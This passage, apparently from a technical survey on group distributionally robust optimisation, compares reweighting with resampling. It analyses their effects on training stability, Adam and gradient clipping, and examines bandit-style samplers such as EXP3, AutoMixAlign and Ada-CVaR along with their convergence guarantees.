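The second argument of An and colleagues applies when η is small. They replace the quadratic losses with V-shaped ones. Group 1's loss is |θ + 1| − 1 on the left, group 2's is |θ − 1| − 1 on the right, and each has a very slight slope on the other side. They then approximate gradient descent by a stochastic differential equation, in which θ drifts downhill while being perturbed by random noise whose variance is η times the gradient variance. After a very long time, the probability distribution of θ stops changing, and they ask which minimum this stationary distribution favours.

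Under resampling, the gradient variance is q_1q_2 = 0.24 around both minima, so the deeper minimum is always more likely. At η = 0.12, the formula makes θ = 1 about a million times as likely as θ = −1. Under reweighting from p, the variance is 3.24 around the deeper minimum and 0.018 around the shallower one, which is the wrong one. The noise drives θ out of the deeper minimum and is much weaker once θ reaches the shallower one. In their simulation at η = 0.12, a reweighted run that began at θ = 0.9 later jumped to −1, while a resampled run stayed.

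For these losses, the lemma predicts that reweighting favours the wrong minimum whenever group 2 makes up less than about 55% of the draws, as it does under uniform draws. But a stationary distribution describes only what happens eventually, and the time needed to leave a minimum grows roughly as the exponential of twice its depth divided by η times the gradient variance. At η = 0.12, that exponent is about 3 for reweighting from p and 28 for uniform draws, so the run with draws from p escapes quickly, while the run with uniform draws would need roughly a trillion steps. In practice, the result is therefore a concern mainly when the draws are very far from q.

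An and colleagues extend the result to several minima and to smooth convex pieces, provided the pieces have matching shapes. In many dimensions they prove it only for noise that is constant within each region, and they regard the general case as open.

### Three experiments

The first two experiments train three-layer networks with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each parameter, and average the results over ten runs. In one, the network predicts which bank customers will take out a deposit, using data on 4,640 who did and 36,548 who did not. In the other, it predicts house values in California, using data on 1,726 homes worth more than $400,000 and 11,767 worth less than $200,000. Both experiments aim to give the two groups equal weight. ROC-AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen depositor a higher score than a randomly chosen non-depositor.

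| Measure | No correction | Reweighting | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, training loss | 0.3221 | 0.2831 | 0.2602 |
| Bank, ROC-AUC on test data | 0.9277 | 0.9312 | 0.9516 |
| Houses, mean squared error | 103,860 | 90,436 to 93,567 | 79,679 |
| Houses, standard deviation over runs | 8,037 | 2,469 to 3,804 | 1,862 |

The ranges cover weights computed for group ratios of 7, 9 and 12. With equal m_g, reweighting would have about 2.5 times the second moment of resampling on the bank data and 2.2 times on the houses, so noise is a plausible cause of the gap, though perhaps not the only one. Resampling here meant adding copies of the smaller group, which makes the dataset about three quarters larger. The networks trained for 5 epochs (passes through the data) on the bank data and 400 on the houses, so if an epoch covered the enlarged dataset, resampling also took about three quarters more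 steps. An and colleagues also do not report tuning the learning rate separately for each method, although their own theory implies that the methods should be compared that way.

The third experiment uses plain stochastic updates without Adam. It estimates the long-run reward in each of 32 states arranged in a ring, where an agent can move left or right. The target policy picks each direction half the time, but the data come from a policy that picks one with probability ½ + c and the other with probability ½ − c. At c = 0.4, reweighting multiplies updates by 0.56 for the more common move and by 5 for the rarer one. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a trajectory of 100,000 steps, reweighted estimates got worse as c grew. Resampled estimates stayed close to the exact values, almost as if the data had come from the target policy. Resampling needed the stored trajectory because it drew from past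 moves out of the current state.

### Batch size, momentum and many dimensions

The lemmas assume one example per step. Averaging b independent draws divides the noise term by b, and the limit at θ = 1 becomes 2/(q_2 × [1 + (1 − s_2)/(s_2 b)]).

| Examples per step | Reweighting from p | Reweighting, uniform draws | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.57 | 2.96 | 3.08 |
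| 32 | 2.60 | 3.23 | 3.27 |
| 128 | 3.11 | 3.31 | 3.32 |

The gap between resampling and reweighting from p falls from a factor of 6 to about 1.25 at a batch size of 32, and nearly disappears at 128.

Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, works against this. According to *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), when noise dominates, momentum has the same effect on stability as dividing the learning rate by 1 − β. When noise is negligible, momentum raises the limit on the learning rate instead. A similar calculation for the two-minimum example, with β = 0.9 and one example per step, gives limits of about 0.037 for reweighting from p and 0.46 for resampling, so the ratio between them rises from 6 to more than 12.

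A network has millions of parameters, and the loss curves differently in each direction. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) shows that stability with small batches depends on how much the curvature varies between batches as well as on its average. Reweighting and resampling, for example, have the same average curvature but different variation. *Momentum in large-batch training* (2026) shows that, for plain stochastic gradient descent in a simplified model, the learning rate can't exceed twice the batch size divided by the sum of the curvatures in all directions. With many directions that sum can be large, so noise may still limit the learning rate at batch sizes where the one-parameter table shows hardly any difference.

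In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested training stability on a language model with 150 million parameters. They froze Adam's scaling at several points in training, replaced the loss with a local quadratic approximation, and changed the learning rate and batch size by factors of up to four. At small and medium batch sizes, training was close to a stability limit set by noise, while at large batch sizes the average curvature set the limit. They did not study group weights, but when noise sets the limit, the extra variance from reweighting should act much like a smaller batch and require a lower learning rate.

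### A q that moves

The two-minimum example uses a fixed q and has no clear equivalent in group DRO. The larger of the two losses is zero for every θ between −2 and 2, so the worst-group objective has the same value at both minima. The stability calculation still applies for whatever q the adversary has reached.

Under resampling, the second moment Σ q_g m_g is a weighted average, so it never exceeds the largest m_g. Under reweighting, it can reach m_g/s_g when all the weight is on group g. That is up to k times larger with uniform draws and, for the 56 waterbirds on land, up to 86 times larger with draws from p. In the two-minimum setting with one example per step, θ = 1 is stable for every possible q only if the learning rate is below 0.2 for reweighting from p, 1 for reweighting from uniform draws, and 2 for resampling. Under reweighting, oscillation can also reinforce itself, because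 it raises a group's loss, the adversary responds with a larger multiplier, and the multiplier makes the oscillation worse.

The ALSO optimiser from *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* samples from p but still avoids the largest multipliers. Its objective uses total group losses, so the multiplier is only k q_g, which is at most k.

Resampling gives the learner a steadier gradient, but it makes the adversary's estimate of the group losses noisier, and therefore q as well. The estimate divides each observed loss by s_g, so its second moment is the sum over groups of the mean squared loss divided by s_g. With four groups whose losses all equal 1, this sum is 16 for uniform draws and about 301 for resampling at q = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01).

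### Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, M of the gradient and V of its square, and moves the parameter by the learning rate times M/(√V + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. *CreditFilter* (2026) proves that multiplying every gradient since the start of training by the same constant leaves these steps unchanged, if ε is zero and nothing clips the gradients. This result does not cover group DRO's loss weights, which differ between groups. In *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), three data sources had different numerical scales, which acted as unintended loss weights. Under Adam, the model learned the source with the largest scale in about 10 steps and the one with the smallest in about 105. With the scales removed from the loss, it learned all three in about 10 steps.

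Adam divides its steps by √V, where V estimates the gradient's second moment, so noise shortens them. If noise dominates the gradient and reweighting raises the second moment by a factor of 3.78, √V rises by a factor of about 1.9 and steps become roughly half as long. This protects against divergence but slows training. The translation experiments of Li and colleagues, which used Adam with the same learning-rate settings for resampling and reweighting, fit this account. Resampling converged faster at every τ, with a wider gap at higher τ, but the two methods eventually reached the same validation loss. A higher learning rate for reweighting might have closed some of the gap.

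Some parameters are used by only one group, such as those for words that occur in a single language. Suppose that each step uses one example and that the group's gradient on such a parameter is a constant a. Then M averages q_g a and V averages (q_g²/s_g)a², so M/√V is about √s_g, which depends on how often the group is drawn but not on its loss weight. The ratio is 0.32 when s_g = 0.1 and 0.77 when s_g = 0.6. This calculation is simplified, but it suggests that under Adam a larger multiplier may do little for the parameters a rare group needs most, while more frequent draws do help.

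The calculation also assumes that V retains information about the group's gradients from one draw to the next. Meterez and colleagues describe how, when a word is absent for too long, V for its parameters decays towards zero and the next gradient can cause a spike. In their tests with frozen scaling, nearly every setting diverged until they removed the most extreme 1% of sequences. Ordinary Adam updates V with the new gradient before dividing, which limits the first step after a long absence to about 3.2 times the learning rate with the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. A group can go undrawn for that long under reweighting from p if it is small, or under resampling if its q is low.

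Changing the weights during training causes a further problem, because V adjusts more slowly than M. For a gradient that suddenly becomes four times larger after 100 steps, *CreditFilter* calculates that Adam's steps grow to 1.93 times their normal length and are still 12% too long 300 steps later. If the change comes after a long run, the peak is 3.23 times the normal length. *Task-Contribution Dynamics of Adam in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) reports a related effect in networks that fit several physical constraints at once. With one adaptive weighting scheme, the mismatch between the shared V and estimates for the separate tasks jumped visibly after each change of weights. The adversary in group DRO usually moves q gradually, which should keep such jumps small. Resampling doesn't rescale any example's gradient, but V still takes time to adjust when the mixture changes.

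*Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* combines moving weights with Adam. It passes Adam twice the current gradient, minus the previous one, a correction meant to damp oscillation between the two players. If the noise in successive batches is independent, the correction multiplies the gradient variance by five. Adam's averaging reduces that factor to about 1.4 in the first-moment estimate M when β₁ = 0.9.

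### Gradient clipping

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a bound C to length C. Private training clips each example's gradient, while language-model training usually clips the gradient of the whole batch. Clipping can undo the loss weights if it is applied after them. Suppose every example has a gradient of length 1 and C = 1. Reweighting from p = (0.9, 0.1) to q = (0.4, 0.6) lengthens each gradient in group 2 to 6, and clipping cuts it back to 1. Group 2 then contributes 0.1 × 1 instead of 0.6, while group 1 still contributes 0.4, so the model trains on a mixture of (0.8, 0.2). Resampling leaves every gradient at length 1, so the model trains on (0.4, 0.6) as intended.

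How often a group is drawn still affects its influence on the update, even when clipping shortens every gradient. *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (2025) finds that gradients from the same class point in similar directions, so after clipping they still add up in proportion to how often the class appears. Hard groups lose some influence under both resampling and reweighting, because their gradients tend to be longer. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) describes clipping as a form of reweighting in which a small clipping bound C favours easy classes.

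*Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) gives an extreme case of this in a toy problem much like the small example. An adaptive rule keeps lowering C until all the minority gradients have the same tiny length, and the update becomes a majority vote. In the small example, reweighting samples drawn from p would keep that vote at nine to one against group B, whatever q the adversary chose. Under resampling, the votes would follow q, so the adversary could still move θ back towards 0.5.

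Clipping each example's gradient before multiplying it by q_g/s_g preserves the weights. In private training, however, one person's data can then move the model by C times the largest multiplier, so the algorithm has to add correspondingly more noise. Clipping the whole batch's gradient distorts the weights less, because it shortens all groups' contributions to that batch by the same factor. Some bias remains if the batches whose gradients exceed C are mostly those that include a rare group with a large multiplier. Stratified batches largely avoid this bias.

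## How the sampler learns which groups to draw

Under resampling, the adversary gets losses only from the groups that training draws, so its information about groups with small q goes out of date. With q = (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and batches of 32, each small group is missing from 72% of batches. With one example per step, the average wait between draws of a small group is 100 steps. The model changes between draws, and its loss on a small group can rise without affecting q.

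Reweighting with uniform draws avoids this problem, because every group keeps appearing whatever its q.

The sampler's problem resembles that of a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) studies a gambler who plays one machine at a time and sees only that machine's payoff. In group DRO, the groups are the machines and the loss is the payoff, because the adversary looks for high losses. If the adversary sees the losses only of the groups it draws, it has bandit feedback. It must then divide its draws between the group that looks worst and groups whose losses may have changed.

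Auer and colleagues make no statistical assumptions about the payoffs, which suits group DRO because the losses change as the model trains. They do assume that the payoffs are fixed in advance, whereas in training each draw changes the model and therefore the later losses. Their estimate of the payoffs is still unbiased, because it depends only on the drawing probabilities and the losses at the current step.

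### Building EXP3

When all the losses are available, the adversary multiplies each q_g by exp(η_q L_g) and rescales. If it observes only the drawn group's loss ℓ, multiplying that group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ) and leaving the others unchanged favours the groups that are drawn more often. Suppose s = (0.9, 0.1) and both groups have a loss of 0.5. The logarithm of the first group's weight then grows by 0.45η_q per step on average, and that of the second by 0.05η_q. The first group's weight grows faster because training draws it more often, and the larger weight makes training draw it more often still. Even if the second group's loss were 0.9, the logarithm of its weight would grow by only 0.09η_q per step on average.

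EXP3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", corrects this by dividing the observed loss by the probability of drawing the group. The second group is still drawn one-ninth as often, but each draw now counts nine times as much. In the notation used so far, one step of the algorithm is as follows.

1. Set s_g = (1 − c) q_g + c/k for every group.
2. Draw one group g from s and observe a loss ℓ on it.
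3. Record ℓ/s_g as the loss estimate for group g and zero for all the others.
4. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ/s_g), then divide every entry of q by their sum.

The estimate is unbiased, as before, because its expected value is s_g × L_g/s_g = L_g.

Step 1 mixes q with the uniform distribution so that every group keeps at least a c/k chance of being drawn. Auer and colleagues explain that without this mixing, a gambler might never discover that a machine with low early payoffs had started to pay well. Mixing also limits how much a single draw can change a weight. If losses are at most 1, no estimate can exceed k/c. Auer and colleagues set the step size to c/k, so the exponent never exceeds 1 and one draw can multiply a weight by at most e ≈ 2.72.

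Suppose three groups have losses of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, q is uniform and η_q = 1/12. Mixing has no effect when q is uniform, so each group has a one-in-three chance of being drawn. If the sampler draws the first group, the estimate is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and the exponent is 2.7/12 = 0.225, which multiplies the group's weight by about 1.25. Rescaling then brings its share to 0.385, up from 0.333. The table gives the result of each possible draw and of a reweighting update that uses all three losses with the same step size.

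| Update | q_1 | q_2 | q_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3 draws group 1 (loss 0.9) | 0.385 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| EXP3 draws group 2 (loss 0.6) | 0.316 | 0.367 | 0.316 |
| EXP3 draws group 3 (loss 0.3) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.350 |
| Average of the three draws | 0.342 | 0.333 | 0.325 |
| Reweighting with all three losses | 0.342 | 0.333 | 0.325 |

The average of the three draws matches the reweighting update to three decimals, but individual updates are much noisier. A draw from group 3 raises that group's weight even though it has the lowest loss, because the estimates for the other two groups are zero. It takes many small updates before the differences between losses affect the weights more than the random choice of group does.

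The 2019 algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues also samples only one group per step, so reweighting does not guarantee full information. But the algorithm draws every group with probability 1/k, so dividing by that probability would multiply all the losses by k, which is equivalent to multiplying the step size by k.

In *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022) apply plain EXP3 to group DRO. Each step draws one group from q without mixing, moves θ along the unweighted gradient and divides the loss by q_g. For their experiments, they used a variant, EXP3P, because plain EXP3 does well on average but varies too much between runs for them to evaluate it reliably. EXP3P's guarantee holds with high probability in a single run.

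On census data covering 48,842 people in six groups by race and sex, Soma and colleagues' samplers approached the best worst-group loss faster than the 2019 algorithm. On synthetic data with 10, 50 and 100 groups, the advantage grew with the number of groups. They tuned the step sizes separately for each algorithm, searching values of η_q from about 0.00004 to 0.001 on the census data. The separate tuning makes the comparison fairer than most, though it covers only linear models trained for two million steps. These results show that bandit feedback doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of resampling when there is time for many small updates.

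### AutoMixAlign's sampler, line by line

AMA-S, the resampling version of AutoMixAlign by Corrado and colleagues, applies the same idea to batches. Its adversary uses excess losses, so L_g and ℓ stand for excess losses in this algorithm.

1. Before training, compute the loss of a reference model on every example and store it with the data.
2. Set q_g = 1/k for every task.
3. Set s_g = (1 − c) q_g + c/k.
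4. Draw b task labels independently from s, and one example for each label.
5. For each task in the batch, average the excess losses of its examples, counting negative values as zero.
6. Divide this average by q_g, multiply q_g by the exponential of the result, and rescale q to sum to 1.
7. Take one gradient step on the average excess loss of the whole batch, with equal weight on every example.
8. Return to line 3.

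Line 7 is ordinary resampling and needs no correction. The difficulty is in lines 5 and 6. When b = 1 and c = 0, the within-task average is the observed loss and q_g is the drawing probability, so the estimate is the unbiased one from EXP3. In the general case, two things change.

The first is small. When c is above zero, training draws from s but line 6 divides by q, so the estimate from a single draw is on average s_g/q_g times the true value. With three tasks and c = 0.1, a task with q_g = 0.01 has s_g ≈ 0.042, so its loss appears about 4.2 times its true size. This favours neglected tasks, but it also removes the limit that mixing places on the estimates, because q_g can fall far below c/k.

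Batch size matters more. An average over the group's examples does not shrink when the group is rare, so a rare group no longer needs the division to compensate for its rarity. It needs it only for the batches in which it is absent. A group appears in a batch with probability 1 − (1 − s_g)^b, so the average of the printed estimate is

L_g × [1 − (1 − s_g)^b] / q_g

For a group with L_g = 0.5 and q_g = s_g = 0.1, this gives the following values.

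| Batch size | Chance that the group appears | Average of the printed estimate | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 57% | 2.85 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 97% | 4.83 | 0.50 |
| 256 | almost 100% | 5.00 | 0.50 |

The remedy is to add up the group's losses and divide by b s_g, the number of examples expected from it. If the group supplies three of 32 examples, each with a loss of 0.5, the estimate is 1.5/3.2 ≈ 0.47 instead of 5. Dividing by the expected count makes the estimate unbiased for every batch size. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* also adds up each group's losses over the batch instead of averaging them.

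The ACL version of AutoMixAlign (Corrado et al., July 2025) has the same average and the same division by q_g as the preprint. Its convergence proof covers a different procedure, which draws one task per step, divides by s_g, takes half of s from the uniform distribution and uses a step size of 1/(4k), or 1/12 for three tasks. The experiments used c = 0.1, a step size of 1 and batches of 256.

### Where the printed update leads

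The effect of the large-batch bias follows from a short calculation that is not in the AutoMixAlign paper. Suppose that every group appears in every batch and that the losses change slowly compared with q. Each update then adds η_q L_g/q_g to the logarithm of q_g, and rescaling subtracts the same amount from all groups. The weights stop moving when L_g/q_g is equal for all groups, which means that

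q_g = L_g / Σ L_j

where the sum runs over all k groups. Under EXP3, a group whose loss stays slightly above the others' gains weight until it has almost all of it. Here a larger q_g makes the group's next increase smaller, so q settles in proportion to the losses. Near this point each update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − η_q Σ L_j. With a step size of 1, the weights settle within a few updates if the losses add up to about 1, and oscillate if they add up to more than 2.

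If we ignore the small uniform share in s, the learner's average step is now based on

Σ q_g ∇L_g = Σ L_g ∇L_g / Σ L_j = ∇(Σ L_g²) / (2 Σ L_j)

The denominator changes the length of the step but not its direction, so the learner roughly minimises the sum of the squared group losses rather than the largest group loss. Squaring gives hard groups extra influence, but lower losses in other groups can still offset a rise in the largest loss.

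The two-group example with L_A = θ² and L_B = 4(1 − θ)² shows the size of the effect.

| Objective | θ | L_A | L_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Sum of squared losses | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Largest loss (group DRO) | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The squared objective gets a little under two thirds of the way from equal weights to group DRO. That may be a reasonable compromise, especially if one group's loss cannot fall much further. But if the code follows the printed algorithm, AMA-S's results are evidence about this softer objective rather than about group DRO.

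The published training curves do not show whether the sampler divides by q_g. In a run with two tasks, one task still had slightly higher excess loss and slightly higher weight at the end. Proportional weights would produce this pattern, whereas EXP3 would keep shifting weight towards the task with the higher loss. However, Corrado and colleagues describe the curves of their reweighting version, which does not divide by q_g, as qualitatively similar.

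Their plot of the coding loss has gaps, which may mean that the losses were computed on the eight examples each processor handled at a time rather than on the full batch of 256. With three tasks and c = 0.1, even a task with almost no weight would be missing from only about one full batch in 5,900, but from 76% of the sets of eight. If the updates of q also used these smaller sets, the weights would settle between those of group DRO and those of the squared objective.

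An implementation with few groups and large batches can use the within-group average without dividing it by anything, as reweighting does, because every group is almost always present. This is simpler than the count-based estimate and less noisy. For a task with s_g = 1/30 in a batch of 256, the random number of examples alone gives the count-based estimate a standard deviation of about 34% of the true loss, and the within-group average avoids this noise. With many groups and frequent absences, the average becomes biased against rarely drawn groups, so the count-based estimate is safer.

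### A sampler over single examples

Bandit feedback is scarcest when every example is its own group. Curi, Jegelka and colleagues developed Ada-CVaR, a sampler for this case, in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019, presented at NeurIPS 2020). Its objective is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of the examples. This is a weaker form of the worst-group objective. With N examples and m = αN, the adversary may put at most 1/m of the weight on any one example, so its best choice is to spread the weight evenly over the m examples with the highest loss.

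The standard way to minimise CVaR draws uniform batches, sets every loss below a threshold to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/α. This is reweighting with an extremely uneven q. At α = 0.01, a batch of 64 contains on average 0.64 examples with losses above the threshold, each with a weight of 100, and 53% of batches contain none. Curi and colleagues attribute both the wasted gradients and the noise to the mismatch between the sampling distribution and the adversary's distribution.

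Ada-CVaR's sampler looks for the worst set of m examples. There are too many possible sets to run EXP3 over all of them, so Ada-CVaR keeps one weight w_i per example. It gives each set of m examples a probability proportional to the product of its members' weights, which is a simple case of a determinantal point process. The probability of drawing example i is then the chance that it belongs to the set, divided by m. This can never exceed 1/m, so the cap on q holds automatically.

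At each step, the sampler draws one example or a small batch from these probabilities. The learner then takes an ordinary gradient step, which Curi and colleagues note has no importance-sampling correction. Only the sampler applies the correction. It divides the observed loss by the drawing probability, scales the result by a step size, and multiplies w_i by the exponential of that value. Computing the probabilities exactly takes on the order of N³ operations for a fixed α. The practical version replaces them with w_i e^ν/(1 + w_i e^ν), where the constant ν makes them add up to m. A tree structure then allows each draw in about log N operations.

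The results on the Adult census data show what the method gained, and where it fell short.

| Method | Test accuracy | CVaR at α = 0.01 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.85 | 3.13 | 0.32 |
| Standard CVaR method, uniform batches | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Ada-CVaR | 0.85 | 1.95 | 0.37 |

The standard method has by far the lowest CVaR because it predicts close to 50% for every example, giving each a loss of about 0.69. Ada-CVaR gives useful predictions and a lower CVaR than ordinary training, without coming near the minimum of the stated objective. One reason may be that Curi and colleagues chose the classification settings by validation accuracy rather than by CVaR. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the sampler trains well than that it optimises the tail.

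With image networks, Ada-CVaR reached 85% training accuracy in 7 epochs, compared with 9 for ordinary training and 21 for a smoothed version of the standard method. The standard method never passed 70%. Time per epoch was about the same for all. Both methods with uniform batches needed much smaller learning rates to avoid numerical overflow, which fits the stability calculations for large multipliers. The networks, such as ResNet-18 and VGG-16, are small by current standards.

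### Collapse onto one group

If one group remains the worst throughout training, group DRO should give it most of the weight. Collapse is a problem when it results from a few unlucky draws, which can happen when the step size is large. In the three-group example with no mixing and η_q = 1 instead of 1/12, a first draw from group 1 raises its share from 0.33 to 0.88. A second draw from group 1, now the most likely outcome, raises its share to 0.95 and leaves 0.023 for each of the other groups.

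A draw from group 3 would then take about 43 steps on average. If its loss is 0.3, the estimate is 0.3/0.023 ≈ 13, and e¹³ is more than 400,000, so the weight of group 3 jumps to over 99.9%, although it has the lowest loss of the three. The estimates are unbiased, but the weights swing between extremes.

A smaller step size makes such jumps rarer, and mixing with the uniform distribution limits how long a low-weight group goes without being drawn. How well mixing works depends on the number of groups relative to the batch size. The table uses c = 0.1, a batch size of 256 and a group with almost no weight in q.

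| Number of groups | Lowest drawing probability | Expected examples per batch | Chance of absence from a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3% | 8.5 | 0.02% |
| 11 | 0.9% | 2.3 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.26 | 77% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.026 | 97% |

With three tasks, the adversary has almost full information, but with a thousand groups, a neglected group appears only about once in 40 batches, so its loss estimate can be badly out of date. In Ada-CVaR's setting, with tens of thousands of individual examples, mixing in uniform sampling hardly helps any particular example. Curi and colleagues tried uniform shares of 0, 0.01 and 0.1, tuning the share as a hyperparameter.

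Mixing also limits how often the sampler can draw the worst group. However bad that group is, at least a share c(k − 1)/k of the draws goes to the others, which is 7.5% with four groups and c = 0.1. The learner trains on this mixture unless it applies the leftover weights q_g/s_g.

Another way to encourage exploration is to change the estimate instead of the sampling probabilities. Zhang and colleagues use a version of EXP3 that gives the drawn group a penalty of 1 − ℓ, which is smaller when the loss is higher. The penalty lowers that group's weight, and the weights of undrawn groups rise after rescaling. The method divides the penalty by q_g + γ instead of q_g, where γ is a small positive number. The average estimate is then the true penalty times q_g/(q_g + γ). At γ = 0.01, this is 99% of the true penalty for a group with q_g = 0.97 but only 50% for one with q_g = 0.01. Because the penalties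 of rarely drawn groups are underestimated, these groups recover weight without any uniform draws. Adding γ also limits the size of the estimates. Zhang and colleagues had to extend the existing analysis of this estimate because the sampler receives the loss of one random example, not the group's true loss.

*Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses the same estimate in a setting where only some groups are available at each step. It sets γ to half the adversary's step size and shrinks both as training goes on.

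### Groups that keep attracting draws

Better exploration does not help with a group whose loss cannot fall. Suppose the labels in one group are fair coin flips, so no model can bring its average log loss below 0.69, while a second group has a loss of 0.5 that training could reduce to 0.1. With η_q = 1/12, the weight of the first group relative to the second grows about fivefold every 100 steps. The sampler has estimated both losses correctly, but it takes nearly all its draws from the first group because that group has the highest loss, even though more training cannot lower it.

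Corrado and colleagues give this as their reason for using excess loss, since a reference model would also have a loss of about 0.69 on the coin flips. Their version removes only part of the problem because it sets negative values to zero before averaging. If the model's loss is 0.2 above the reference on half of a group's examples and 0.2 below on the other half, the true average excess is zero, but the clipped average is 0.1. The sampler can therefore keep drawing from a group with very variable losses after the model has matched the reference on average.

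Soma and colleagues propose a cap on q to keep a few outlier groups from dominating the objective. With ten groups and a limit of 1/3 on each q_g, the adversary must spread its weight over at least three groups, and the objective becomes the average loss of the worst three. If only one of those three cannot improve, the other two still receive two thirds of the weight. Ada-CVaR's limit of 1/m has the same effect for single examples. Setting the cap requires guessing how many groups are outliers, and if the guess is too low, the outliers can still receive all the weight.

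A penalty on q restrains the adversary more gradually. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* adds one specifically to prevent collapse. For groups of equal size, its adversary maximises

Σ q_g L_g − λ Σ q_g log(q_g/r_g)

where r is a reference distribution, often uniform, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum after λ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when q = r and grows as q moves away. For fixed losses, the best q_g is proportional to r_g exp(L_g/λ). With losses of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and a uniform r, this gives the following weights.

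| λ | q_1 | q_2 | q_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The weights now depend on how large the differences between losses are, not on how long those differences have lasted. In the coin-flip example with λ = 0.3, the hopeless group would settle at about two thirds of the weight instead of taking nearly all of it. The penalty also keeps every q_g above zero, which helps a sampler explore. But the learner minimises a softened maximum, and a large λ brings the objective close to ordinary training on the mixture r.

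A third approach smooths the losses before they reach the adversary. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* groups prompts by difficulty and keeps a score for each group. Each update replaces the score with (1 − β) times the old score plus β times the latest average loss. With β = 0.1, this cuts the variance of independent noise to about a nineteenth, but after a lasting change in the loss, the score needs about seven observations to move halfway to its new level. If a sampler draws a group in one batch out of 20, seven observations take about 140 batches. The delay matters less in the paper's own method, which uses reweighting, so each difficulty group appears as often as its prompts do.

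The paper also offers the option of dividing a group's average loss by the group's share of the current batch, with a lower limit on that share, to keep common groups from outweighing rare ones with high losses. But a within-group average is already independent of the group's size, so the division favours rare groups even when their losses are lower. A group with a loss of 0.4 and 5% of the batch would count as 8, while one with a loss of 0.8 and 50% of the batch would count as 1.6.

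## Convergence guarantees and a worst group that keeps changing

Training can produce a good model even if the sampler's estimates are noisy at every step, as long as the errors don't build up. Convergence theorems for group DRO measure this build-up as regret.

### Regret and the averaged model

Let F(θ, q) = Σ q_g L_g(θ) be the weighted loss, and let θ_t and q_t be the model and the adversary's weights at step t of T. The learner's regret compares its total loss with that of the best single model against the same weights:

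R_θ = Σ_t F(θ_t, q_t) − min over θ of Σ_t F(θ, q_t)

The adversary's regret is how much more loss the best fixed q would have caused against the same models:

R_q = max over q of Σ_t F(θ_t, q) − Σ_t F(θ_t, q_t)

A player has low regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the regret per step shrinks towards zero. Let θ̄ and q̄ be the averages of θ_t and q_t over training. If every L_g is convex, the loss of the averaged model is at most the average of the losses, so

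max over g of L_g(θ̄) ≤ max over g of (1/T) Σ_t L_g(θ_t)

= (1/T) Σ_t F(θ_t, q_t) + R_q/T

≤ min over θ of F(θ, q̄) + (R_θ + R_q)/T

≤ min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ) + (R_θ + R_q)/T

The middle lines apply the two definitions, and the last line holds because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term. The averaged model's worst-group loss is therefore within (R_θ + R_q)/T of that of the minimax solution, the model with the lowest possible worst-group loss.

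### Counting examples

Sample complexity is the number of examples an algorithm must draw to bring this gap below a target ε. It allows a fairer comparison than the number of steps, because some algorithms use one example per step and others use k. The table gives orders of magnitude for convex losses between 0 and 1. W is the diameter of the region that θ may occupy, multiplied by the largest gradient length.

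| Source | Method | Examples per step | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Reweighting, uniform draws | 1 | k²(W² + log k)/ε² |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reweighting, stratified | k | k(W² + log k)/ε² |
| Zhang and colleagues | Resampling | 1 | (W² + k log k)/ε² |
| Soma and colleagues | Lower bound for any method | Any | (W² + k)/ε² |

Zhang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2023) cut the draws per step from one per group to one overall, and gave both algorithms the same total of order k log k/ε². This is correct if W is treated as a constant, but if W is large, the stratified method's total can be up to k times larger because examples from low-weight groups add little to the gradient.

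With ten groups and W = 10, the constants in Zhang and colleagues' theorems give about 40,900/ε² examples for stratified reweighting and 4,650/ε² for resampling. With W = 1, the totals are 1,320/ε² and 780/ε². Stratified reweighting needs fewer steps, however. At W = 1, it needs 132/ε² steps, while resampling needs 780/ε². These figures are theoretical guarantees, and either algorithm may do better in practice.

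The factor of k² in the 2019 algorithm's bound comes partly from its proof. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the size of the gradient estimates, which uniform draws multiply by up to k. But the estimate for a group is large only when that group is drawn. If we weight the adversary's squared estimates by q, as the analysis of EXP3 does, their expected sum is at most k rather than k². The learner's second moment also grows by a factor of at most k. With these two bounds, the total should fall to about k(W² + log k)/ε², the same as for stratified reweighting.

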